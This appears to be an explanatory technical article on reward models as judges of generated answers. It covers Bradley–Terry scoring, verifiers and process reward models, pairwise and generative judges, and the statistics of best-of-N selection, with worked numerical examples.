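# Reward models as judges of generated answers: selecting and fusing candidate responses with learned scores

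## What is a reward model, and what does its score mean?

A reward model is a machine learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers train it so that, among answers to the same prompt, better ones get higher numbers. Reward models are best known from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that adjusts a language model until its answers score well. Developers can also use a reward model without changing the language model. They generate several answers to the same prompt, score each one, and use the scores to decide what the user receives.

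Suppose a user asks why bread dough rises, and a language model, the generator, writes four answers. These four are the candidate pool. A reward model might score them like this:

| Candidate | Content | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yeast ferments sugars and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps | 1.2 |
| B | Yeast gives off gas; dough rises more slowly in a cold kitchen | 0.4 |
| C | Air in the dough expands in the heat of the oven; no mention of yeast | −0.3 |
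| D | A recipe for bread, with no explanation | −1.9 |

One option is to return A and discard the rest, which is best-of-N sampling with N equal to four. The other is to give some of the candidates to a language model to write a fifth answer, perhaps with the chemistry from A and the cold kitchen from B. This is called fusion, and the model that writes the new answer is the fusor. Fusion can produce an answer better than any of the four, which selection cannot do, but a fusor that copies C's mistake will produce something worse than A.

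Generating candidates first and ranking them afterwards is older than today's language models. Statistical translation systems of the 2000s already produced lists of candidate translations for a second model to reorder, and search engines had long learned their rankings from users' clicks. In summarization, Böhm and colleagues (2019) fitted a reward function to human ratings of 2,500 news summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, scaled this up at OpenAI with about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They used the reward model mainly for reinforcement learning, but also to pick the best of N samples. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) made selection the main method. Its system generated 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and returned the highest-scoring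 one. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) did the same for long answers that a version of GPT-3 had researched with a text-based web browser. Human judges preferred the best of 64 such answers to those written by human demonstrators 56% of the time.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Most reward models learn from pairs. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and marks the better one, and the training set is a long list of such verdicts. Nobody ever writes down a score. To get from verdicts to scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. In the original version, which Wu (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, takes as a starting point, every object has a positive strength w, and object a beats object b with probability w(a) / (w(a) + w(b)). Writing each strength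 as e raised to a score r turns this into

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of zero gives 50%, and large differences give probabilities close to 0% or 100%. The difference between candidates A and B is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model predicts a 69% chance that an annotator prefers A to B. The difference between A and D is 3.1, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A to D is 96%.

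Training adjusts the model until such predictions match the verdicts as well as possible. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the annotator chose A over B, the loss is 0.37; if the annotator chose B, it is 1.17. Training adjusts both scores in either case, and the size of the loss gradient for each score equals the probability the model gave to the annotator choosing the other answer, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence therefore hardly affect it. Minimizing the average loss is a maximum likelihood fit, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives. Developers commonly make only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The loss can also easily handle ties, which Nakano and colleagues counted as half a win for each side.

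An ordinary language model converts the text it reads into a vector of numbers at every token (a word or piece of a word), and its last layer uses that vector to predict the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the last layer with a scalar head, a set of learned weights that reduces the vector to a single number, the score. They usually use the vector at the final token because it is the first one computed after the network has read the whole answer. The 70-billion-parameter reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) have this design and are built on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Other judges compare two answers directly or write a critique before giving a score.

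The formula makes the strong assumption that a single score per answer can account for the preferences between every pair. In the bread example, A scores 0.8 above B and B scores 0.7 above C, so A must score 1.5 above C, which means that 82% of annotators should prefer A to C. If only 60% do, no set of scores reproduces all three preference rates. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general condition for an exact fit, which is that the log odds of the preferences add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Human verdicts are unlikely to meet this condition exactly, so the fitted scores are a compromise, but they often work well in practice.

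### How to read a score

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. If we add 100 to every score in the table, A still beats B with a probability of 69%, the loss is the same for every pair, and no amount of comparison data could distinguish the two versions. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves the training objective unchanged. Training therefore doesn't force the scores for a question about bread and those for a question about tax onto a common level, and a score of 1.2 might belong to the best answer in one pool and the worst in another.

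The model card for NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward* says that a higher score means a better answer to the same prompt, but that "the same cannot be said" of answers to different prompts. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, needed a quantity that, for any prompt, they could weigh against the compute used, so they replaced each raw score with the probability that a new answer from the same generator would score lower.

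Adding or subtracting a constant from all the scores for a prompt doesn't affect which answer is chosen from a single pool. In *Poolwise* (2026), subtracting one offset per prompt never changed the order of the answers to any of 378 prompts. The offset does matter for rules such as "discard everything below zero", and for taking the median score of several reward models whose levels differ. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take such medians, so they added a small penalty to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Stiennon and colleagues had used a simpler convention, shifting all scores by the same amount so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. A single shift sets the overall level but doesn't remove the differences in level between prompts.

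These differences arise because annotators usually compare answers to the same prompt, which the formula does not require. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues for letting them compare answers to different prompts, partly because such answers tend to differ more in quality and are easier to rank correctly. These comparisons would also put scores for different prompts on a common scale, though it is not obvious how an annotator should compare a good answer about bread with a mediocre one about tax.

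The size of a score difference also deserves some suspicion. Skywork, a developer of open reward models, publishes the scores that two of its models give to a right and a wrong solution of the same word problem. The 27-billion-parameter model gives 0.5625 to the right solution and −8.5 to the wrong one, while the 8-billion-parameter model gives 13.6875 and −9.1875. Both models rank the solutions correctly. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, however, the first gap means odds of about 8,600 to 1 that the right solution is preferred, and the second means odds of more than 8 billion to 1. Both models learned from only some 80,000 pairs, which is too little data to support such odds. The loss keeps shrinking as the gap between a chosen and a rejected answer widens, so training can keep stretching the scale long after the model has learned the order. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*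 (2026) accordingly warns against comparing score margins between models. Stretching the scale does not affect which candidate is selected, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change their order.

A's score of 1.2 gives σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77, so the reward model predicts that annotators would prefer A to an imaginary answer to the same prompt with a score of zero about 77% of the time. This is not the probability that A is correct, and a score of zero has no fixed meaning. If the generator had written only C and D, C would have won with a predicted preference of 83%, even though it is wrong about the yeast.

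### Scores from right and wrong labels

When a task's answers can be marked right or wrong, developers can train a verifier, a reward model that predicts whether an answer, or a step in it, is correct. Cobbe and colleagues trained a generator on their school mathematics problems, then used it to write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by checking its final number. They trained the verifier to predict this label from the problem and the solution. The verifier made a prediction after every token, which ultimately worked better than making a single prediction at the end of the solution.

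*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), gives the usual loss for a solution with label y (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) and predicted probability p as −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. Cobbe and colleagues used squared error instead. Both losses compare a solution's score with its own label, not with another solution's score, so the scores have no free constant. A verifier's scores of 0.9 on one problem and 0.3 on another are therefore on the same scale. If the highest score in a pool is 0.04, then by the verifier's estimate probably none of the candidates is correct, which a preference score cannot indicate.

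The reliability of that reading depends on the labels and on how well the model fits them. A solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning is still labeled correct. Correct solutions can also be scored too low. In one example from Cobbe and colleagues, the verifier gave a correct solution a low score, possibly because the problem mentioned both "4 times" and "4 potatoes".

Developers can also train on ratings, using the squared difference between the predicted and given ratings as the loss. Ratings have a fixed scale, but adding them to comparison data does not guarantee comparable scores. NVIDIA's model is trained on both, and the warning on its model card still applies.

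### Proxy score and true reward

A reward model's score is a proxy for the true reward, the quality one actually wants, such as correctness or people's considered preference. The two can differ for mundane reasons. For example, a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters, tested by Stiennon and colleagues, was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary with small edits that also made it shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

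A reward model can predict annotators' choices well and still score a worse answer above a better one. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* considers annotators who are not paying full attention and fall back on a habit, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers. Bradley–Terry scores can represent such a habit perfectly, so the fitted model reproduces it and reverses the correct order of two answers whenever the habit outweighs the difference in quality that the annotators noticed. Held-out comparisons from the same inattentive annotators would not reveal the problem.

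Measuring the true reward is expensive, and people do not fully agree on it. The researchers who defined the summarization task for Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. To avoid the cost, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They could then compute both the proxy score and the "true" score for as many answers as they liked. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether a numerical true reward exists when the only evidence is comparisons, and instead use the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system's answers win. Their doubt seems reasonable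 for essays but has little force for arithmetic, where an answer is either right or wrong.

### Pool coverage and training coverage

Researchers use "coverage" for two unrelated properties. One of them, pool coverage, is how likely the generator is to put a good answer in the pool. Cobbe and colleagues found that when they trained their generator for too long, its single best guess kept improving, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell sharply because its attempts had become too alike. Sriraman and Block formalize pool coverage by measuring what share of an ideal model's answers are at least M times more likely under that model than under the generator. If that share is large, the generator may need very many draws to produce a good answer.

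Training coverage is how well the reward model's training data represent the prompts and answers it has to judge. Of the roughly 21,500 comparisons that Nakano and colleagues collected, 98% concerned questions from a single Reddit forum, "Explain Like I'm Five", so a score for an answer about contract law would be based on very little relevant data. The answers in the comparisons matter as much as the questions. A theorem in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that when human preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each answer appeared in the comparisons. Two teams could therefore use the same annotators and prompts but end up with reward models that disagree, because they drew the answers from different generators.

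## What kinds of judge can rank a pool of answers?

A reward model with a scalar head scores each answer on its own, so ranking N candidates takes N calls, which can run in parallel. Adding another candidate does not change the existing scores. Some developers add synthetic comparisons to the human ones in the training data. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model make an answer better or worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy, and trained a reward model on the resulting pairs. They also attached pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labelled each pair a tie, so that length or formatting alone would not earn a higher score.

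Other judges take two answers as input at once, are trained on different labels, or write an assessment before giving a verdict. Many of them need more compute, and how much this improves accuracy depends heavily on the task.

### Pairwise models

Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the pool holds four answers:

| Candidate | Content | Scalar score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Two sentences: air scatters short wavelengths most, and blue light has a short wavelength | 1.1 |
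| B | A long, orderly account of scattering that gives blue light a longer wavelength than red | 1.6 |
| C | Air scatters blue light more than red; no reason given | 0.7 |
| D | The sky reflects the sea | −1.5 |

The scalar model would select B, because a long, orderly text with one reversed fact resembles the good explanations in its training data. A pairwise model takes the question, A and B as a single sequence, so it can directly compare the answers' contradictory claims about the wavelength of blue light. It outputs a margin that is positive if the first answer is better and negative if the second is.

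Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, built a pairwise model called PairRanker to choose among the answers of eleven language models. They argued that scoring answers one at a time works when the candidates differ plainly but misses the subtle differences between answers from several capable models. They labeled the training pairs with automatic metrics rather than human judgments, treating the answer rated closer to a reference answer as the better one. Five pairs per prompt were enough for decent results.

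A pairwise verdict can change when the two answers swap places. PairRanker therefore shuffles the order during training and reads every pair both ways round when it ranks a pool. Subtracting one reading from the other gives a net margin for each pair. For the answers about the sky, the net margins might be:

| | over A | over B | over C | over D | Sum | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 3 |
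| B | −0.6 | – | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.5 | – | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| D | −2.0 | −1.5 | −1.8 | – | −5.3 | 0 |

Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of turning such comparisons into a choice. Adding up each candidate's margins puts A first with a total of 2.9. Counting wins, regardless of their size, also puts A first, with three. The third rule needs the least computation because it doesn't fill in the whole matrix. It takes the candidates in random order, compares the first two, then compares the winner of each comparison with the next candidate until none is left. A beats every other candidate here, so it wins in any order. All three rules choose A, whereas the scalar model chose B.

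The full matrix takes N(N − 1) readings, which is 12 for this pool and 9,900 for a pool of 100. The single pass needs N − 1 comparisons, which is 99 for a pool of 100, or 198 readings if the model reads each pair in both orders. The single pass finds a winner but doesn't rank the rest. Adding up the margins worked best in the experiments with PairRanker.

The rules can disagree when the comparisons form a loop. Suppose the model had put C ahead of A by 0.2 and left the other margins as they are. Now A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each has two wins, so counting wins produces a tie that needs another rule to break it. In the single pass, whichever of the three comes up last wins, because it always beats the survivor of the other two, so the result depends on the random order. Adding up the margins still picks A, with 2.4 against 1.5 for C and 1.4 for B. But those totals include the margins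 over D. If C had beaten D by 3.0 instead of 1.8, C would have won with 2.7, even though the margins among A, B and C were unchanged.

A scalar model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a benefit if such a loop in a pairwise model is noise, but not if people's own preferences are circular.

### Verifiers for solutions and for steps

An outcome verifier, such as the one Cobbe and colleagues trained on final numbers, scores a whole solution. A process verifier, which most papers call a process reward model, scores every step. It usually processes the solution once, producing a score at the end of each step, so it uses about as much compute per candidate as a scalar model of the same size. Most of the extra work is in labelling the steps for training.

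People labelled the steps in PRM800K, a widely used dataset of solutions to competition mathematics problems. The common automatic substitute is Monte Carlo labelling, in which a language model continues the solution several times from a given step and the label depends on how many continuations reach the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) of Alibaba's Qwen team compared human and Monte Carlo labelling in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They point out that Monte Carlo labels measure the chance of success from a step onwards, which can differ from whether the step is correct because a continuation can recover from a wrong step or go wrong after a correct one.

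On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, a verifier trained on 264,000 human-labelled samples scored 56.5 on average, and one trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo samples scored 40.1. But when the same verifiers picked the best of eight solutions, accuracy was 64.9% with the human labels and 65.9% with the Monte Carlo labels. A verifier can therefore be good at picking solutions with the right final answer and poor at locating the errors in the others. The team then kept only the samples for which the Monte Carlo labels and a language model acting as judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the data.

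To rank solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number, and the rule matters. Here are two solutions to the same problem:

| | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Geometric mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1 | 0.9 for each of six steps | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Solution 2 | 0.95, 0.70, 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step, which ranks solution 1 first. The product treats the scores as independent probabilities that each step is right. Solution 2 has the higher product despite its doubtful middle step, because solution 1 has more steps and each one lowers the product. The geometric mean, the n-th root of the product for n steps, removes this length penalty. The last step's score makes most sense with Monte Carlo labels, where it estimates whether the finished solution is right. *Easy-to-Hard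 Generalization* (2024) found that the last step's score worked much better for verifiers with such labels than for those with human step labels. In the same paper, the minimum did well for best-of-N and the product did well for score-weighted voting.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows common practice in combining step scores. It multiplies them for verifiers that classify steps as right or wrong, and takes the minimum for verifiers whose step scores can be any real number. Multiplying would make little sense for the second kind, since the product of two negative scores is positive.

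The rule for combining step scores changes which solution wins much more often than it changes accuracy. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) kept a Qwen verifier's step scores fixed for pools of 32 solutions and compared the product with the geometric mean. The two rules picked different solutions for 216 of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500, but the product picked a correct solution for 372 problems and the geometric mean for 369. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) compared the last step's score with the product for four generators, and average accuracy never differed by more than about a point. For problems with images, *Grounding the Score* (2026) found that the geometric mean was the best or nearly the best of five rules.

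The product does seem more brittle than the geometric mean. Zheng replaced one candidate in each pool with a copy of a solution that lacked a single step. This changed the product's choice more often than the geometric mean's in all 14 combinations of seven verifiers and two benchmarks. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points, though it was not statistically significant in three of the combinations.

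### Letting later steps repair a mistake

The minimum and the product hold an early mistake against a solution for good, even if the next step corrects it. Reasoning models often do correct themselves. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore train a verifier to predict two probabilities for each step: α, that the step breaks reasoning that was valid until then, and β, that it repairs reasoning that was not. The probability g that the reasoning is valid after step t is

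g(t) = g(t−1) · (1 − α(t)) + (1 − g(t−1)) · β(t), with g(0) = 1.

Suppose the first step has α = 0.1, which gives g = 0.9. The second step looks like a mistake, with α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, and g falls to 0.37. The third step corrects it, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, and g rises to 0.86, which is the solution's score. If every β were zero, the score would be the product of the values 1 − α, which is 0.34.

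The chain also reduces the number of step labels needed for training. The final g depends on every earlier step, so one label for the final answer can train the predictions for all of them. Gan and colleagues used a fifth of PRM800K, and for each solution with step labels they used three with only an outcome label.

The method was only slightly better than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the verifier that the Qwen team released, at picking from a finished pool. On MATH-500, averaged over six generators and pools of 8 to 128 answers, it picked a correct solution 74.4% of the time, against 74.1% for the Qwen verifier. A version trained without step labels reached 74.2%. A single generated answer was right 64.4% of the time.

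The method helped much more in beam search, where a verifier ranks unfinished solutions and the search keeps only the best four each round. It led Qwen2.5-Math-PRM there by 5.6 points. Leaving out the step labels also lowered its ProcessBench score by 9.6 points. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that process verifiers are often better than outcome verifiers at selection when reliable step labels exist. These results suggest that this advantage can nearly vanish when outcome labels for the same kind of problem are plentiful, and that search and finding errors are stronger reasons to use step labels.

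### Models that write a critique first

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a verdict. It may grade a single answer or choose the better of two. Some versions take the probability of a word such as "Yes" as the score, which separates candidates more finely than a plain yes or no. Developers typically train these models first on written critiques and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the verdict matches the label.

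DeepSeek-GRM (Liu et al., 2025) learns to write evaluation principles for each prompt and then critique the answers against them. This suits open-ended prompts, since a wedding speech and a tax question call for different standards. It also creates a new way to fail, because a fluent critique can still lead to the wrong verdict if the principles leave out an important requirement.

A generative model can judge the same answer several times. Each run produces a different critique, and averaging the scores or taking a vote reduces the influence of a single bad critique. Rerunning a scalar model gains nothing because it returns the same score every time. DeepSeek-GRM was designed with repeated judging in mind, and the agentic verifier described below also picked better answers when it ran several checks per candidate.

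However, more text does not help by itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Length Scaling*, distinguish breadth, judging by many criteria, from depth, solving the problem first and then checking the answers against that solution. A chemistry question about which reaction is most likely needs depth. In one example, a model with broad critiques chose the wrong answer because that answer covered more of the options. Breadth helped with a question asked in Japanese, where one answer was detailed but written in English. The depth version focused on the history and missed the language.

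The averages show the same trade-off. Compared with training on unstructured critiques, training on broad ones raised accuracy on preference tasks from 68.2% to 69.3% but lowered it on correctness tasks from 72.2% to 70.2%. Training on deep critiques raised accuracy on correctness tasks to 72.8% but lowered it on preference tasks to 65.9%. The Mix-GRM model learned from broad critiques for preference and deep ones for correctness, and it beat both specialized versions on both kinds of task. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 72.6% on preference and 78.7% on correctness. Although the labels in that stage covered only the verdicts, the share of critiques whose style suited the task rose from 73% to 95%.

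Mix-GRM compares answers in pairs, and its judgements average 731 tokens each. Comparing every pair in a pool of ten would take 45 judgements and about 33,000 tokens, while a single pass through the pool would take nine judgements and about 6,600 tokens.

### Agentic verifiers

A critique can repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch, because the model writes it with the flawed solution in view. Agentic verifiers work through several rounds and run tools. *AgentV-RL*, by Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), combines two checks. The forward check splits the solution into small steps and tests whether each follows from the one before, running Python code for the calculations. The backward check starts from the final answer and tests whether it meets the conditions of the problem. Suppose the answer must be a positive number whose square is 9, and the solution ends with −3. Every line of algebra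 may be correct, but the backward check should catch the wrong sign.

Both checks end in "True" or "False", and the probability of "True" serves as the score. The training data were 15,000 synthetic checks, followed by reinforcement learning on 50,000 more examples with a reward for the right verdict. The result is a single model with 4 billion parameters that can play both parts. The following table gives its accuracy in picking from 128 candidates, next to other judges of the same pools:

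| Judge | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentV-RL, 4B | 79.0% | 93.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted to judge | 72.4% | 92.2% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (process verifier) | 70.2% | 95.4% | 46.7% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (scalar) | 55.4% | 91.5% | 40.0% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B (scalar) | 53.8% | 87.6% | 36.7% |

AgentV-RL's headline result is a 25.2-point lead over the Skywork model on MATH-500. Skywork was trained on general preferences, so it is a weak baseline for mathematics. AgentV-RL leads the process verifier by 8.8 points and the model it started from by 6.6. On GSM8K, the school math problems from Cobbe and colleagues, the process verifier scores higher. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the seven-point lead there amounts to two problems.

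A full check of one solution took 8,349 tokens on average, compared with 2,560 for the untrained model's single critique. When Zhang and colleagues ran 128 checks at a time on one processor, the full check took 323 seconds and the single critique took 119. At that rate, judging 128 candidates takes more than a million tokens. Running only the forward or only the backward check halves the computation and still gives competitive results. The trained verifier also beat its starting model outside mathematics, on programming problems and on questions that require combining several documents.

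### Scores from a tuned generator's own probabilities

Developers can also get a reward model without adding a scalar head. Direct preference optimization, a popular way of tuning a language model on comparisons, makes chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. The tuned model then gives an implicit score to an answer y for a prompt x:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Here π is the probability of the answer under the tuned model, π_ref is its probability under the model before tuning, and β is a fixed positive number (not the repair probability above). Each model processes each candidate once, so scoring N candidates takes 2N passes and generates no new text.

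These scores are convenient but often less accurate than those of scalar models. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained implicit and scalar models from the same language models, on the same comparisons and with the same loss. After training on general chat, the scalar models ranked 75.2% of new pairs from the same dataset correctly and the implicit ones 64.6%. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, the figures were 66.5% and 60.2%.

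One explanation for why scalar reward models handle paraphrases better than implicit ones is that the two compute scores differently. A scalar head scores a vector that represents the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. If training raises the score of "I agree", the score of "That is my view too" is likely to rise with it. An implicit score adds up the log-probabilities of the specific tokens in the answer. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so making "agree" more likely makes the alternatives less likely, and a paraphrase that uses them can lose score. In a small experiment with statements of agreement and disagreement, both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models still ranked perfectly, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time.

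Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do badly because they must learn to produce good answers as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models recognized 99.3% of them, slightly more than the scalar models did, but could not produce any.

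Implicit models trained on chat ranked answers about mathematics and code correctly 72.0% of the time, against 62.1% for scalar models, though the researchers have not established why. But the candidates in a pool are often different wordings of much the same answer, and a score tied to particular tokens is least reliable for comparing those.

### Which designs lead in 2026, and on what

For hard problems with checkable answers, judges that reason before giving a verdict perform better than those that don't, and tools widen the gap. In direct comparisons, Liu and colleagues similarly found that generative reward models typically beat scalar ones built on the same language model at selecting answers to reasoning problems. Generative reward models also tend to select better answers when the underlying model is better at solving such problems itself.

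For general use, general-purpose models with no special training as judges did best in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. Averaged over five reward model benchmarks, Gemini 3 Flash scored 87.2% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 86.4%. Mix-GRM was the best of the smaller open models at 79.4%, ahead of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter scalar model at 76.5% and the 16-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM at 65.2%. However, the scalar model, which gives a score without writing a critique, had the highest scores among the open models on RewardBench and RewardBench 2, so writing a critique does not guarantee a better verdict.

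A scorer that needs little compute is often enough when its training matches the task. The process verifier that won on GSM8K, for example, read each solution only once. Even a separate language model may be unnecessary. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) describes a two-layer scorer that reads the vectors the generator computes while writing. The scorer was trained on 10,000 automatically checked solutions, and its scores were used to weight a vote among 64 solutions to each problem. It beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in every comparison, by up to 4.2 points, with negligible extra compute. *TrajSelector* (2025) also reads the generator's vectors, with a scorer of 0.6 billion parameters. Both methods need access to the generator's internals, so neither works with models available only through a paid interface.

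When volume is high, Liu and colleagues suggest lightweight or cascaded checking. For example, a scalar model could cut a pool of 128 answers to the best eight, and an agentic verifier could examine only those. At AgentV-RL's rate, this would take about 67,000 tokens instead of a million, but the verifier would never examine a correct answer that the scalar model had ranked ninth.

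## How much is gained by returning the highest-scored answer?

Best-of-N draws N answers independently from the generator and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. Generating N answers takes N times as much compute as generating one, so the method's practical value depends on how much better the selected answer is than an ordinary draw.

### Which answers best-of-N returns

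Suppose a generator has only three possible answers to a prompt. It writes a good one 20% of the time, a middling one 50% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, and the reward model ranks them in that order. Best-of-4 returns the bad answer only if all four draws are bad, which has a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. It returns the middling answer if no draw is good and at least one is middling, with a probability of 0.8⁴ − 0.3⁴, or 40.1%. That leaves 59.0% for the good answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the general rule. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than the answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Best-of-N then returns y with probability

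F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

As N grows, the returned answers look less and less like the generator's ordinary output. The usual measure of this shift is the KL divergence, which takes the ratio of an answer's probability under best-of-N to its probability under the generator, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the returned answers. If no two draws ever tie, the ratio depends only on an answer's rank. An answer that outscores a share u of the generator's output becomes N · u^(N−1) times as likely as before. With N = 16, the very best answers become 16 times as likely, while a median answer becomes about 0.0005 times as likely. Averaging the logarithm gives

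log N − (N − 1)/N,

which for N = 16 is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms).

Many papers had treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is in general only an upper bound, because a generator can write the same answer more than once. For the three answers above and N = 4, the formula gives 0.64 nats, while the true value is 0.52. If the generator is equally likely to write one good answer or one bad one, the formula's value grows without limit as N increases, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, because half of the original output was already good. For long answers, where identical draws are rare, the formula is nearly exact.

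A small divergence is desirable because it implies that the generator keeps most of its other abilities. Best-of-N causes little divergence. Gao and colleagues put it at about 6 nats for a pool of 1,000 answers and about 10 for a pool of 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence for a similar amount of optimization, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

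The win rate against the generator has an even simpler formula. If one new answer is drawn in addition to the pool of N and there are no ties, each of the N + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score. The pool's winner therefore outscores the new answer with probability N/(N + 1), which is 94.1% for N = 16. With ties, this too is an upper bound. However, these wins are based on the reward model's own scores, and a person comparing the same two answers would prefer the winner less often.

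### Why the gains slow down

Suppose that, across a generator's answers to one prompt, true reward and proxy score are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6. The highest of 16 proxy scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, but the true reward of that answer averages only 0.6 × 1.77, or 1.06, standard deviations above its mean. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves the general result by splitting the true reward into two parts, one proportional to the proxy score (here equal to 0.6 times it) and one independent of it. Selection depends only on the proxy score, so the independent part still averages zero in the selected answer. An answer with a true reward 1.06 standard deviations above the mean is better than about 86% of the generator's output, whereas a score of 1.77 would suggest 96%.

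| N | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 3.17 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.70 | 4.55 |
| 1,024 | 3.25 | 1.95 | 5.93 |

Each row has four times as many candidates as the one above it, yet the true reward rises by 0.62, then 0.44, 0.35, 0.29 and 0.25. The gains shrink because very high scores are rare. The share of a normal distribution above a height x shrinks roughly like e^(−x²/2), and the best of N draws tends to lie near the height that about one draw in N exceeds. Setting e^(−x²/2) equal to 1/N gives x ≈ √(2 ln N). This approximation is too high for small pools (2.35 instead of 1.77 for N = 16), but it describes how the gain grows in large ones, where doubling the gain means raising N to the fourth power. Because the divergence grows roughly like log N,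 the gain is roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues saw approximately this pattern in their proxy scores at high divergence.

Under the same model, a perfect judge choosing among 16 answers gains 1.77 standard deviations of true reward, and a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.6 with true reward needs about 370 answers to match it. Reddy M and Karmakar also give a simpler rule, that a judge with correlation ρ needs N^(1/ρ²) answers to match a perfect judge choosing among N, but they warn that it greatly overstates the number needed for pools of practical size. Here it would give about 2,200.

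Real judges can do much better or much worse than their correlation suggests. In one of Reddy M and Karmakar's tests, on small synthetic programs, a judge with a correlation of about 0.5 achieved 32% of what a perfect judge would have at N = 4,096. Language models judging real code had a correlation of about 0.12 but achieved 74% at N = 32. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, and mostly the order near the top, which an ordinary correlation describes badly. When Reddy M and Karmakar estimated the correlation from ranks instead, their predictions for the language model judges had a median error of about 4%. The normal model also implies that a larger pool never hurts, which is not true of real reward models.

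### The ceiling for tasks with right answers

If a single draw is correct with probability p, a pool of N contains at least one correct answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each independent draw for a problem has probability p = 0.1 of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 81.5% for 16 draws and 99.5% for 50. This chance is the pool coverage for that problem. No method that only selects among the draws can exceed it, and oracle selection reaches it by definition.

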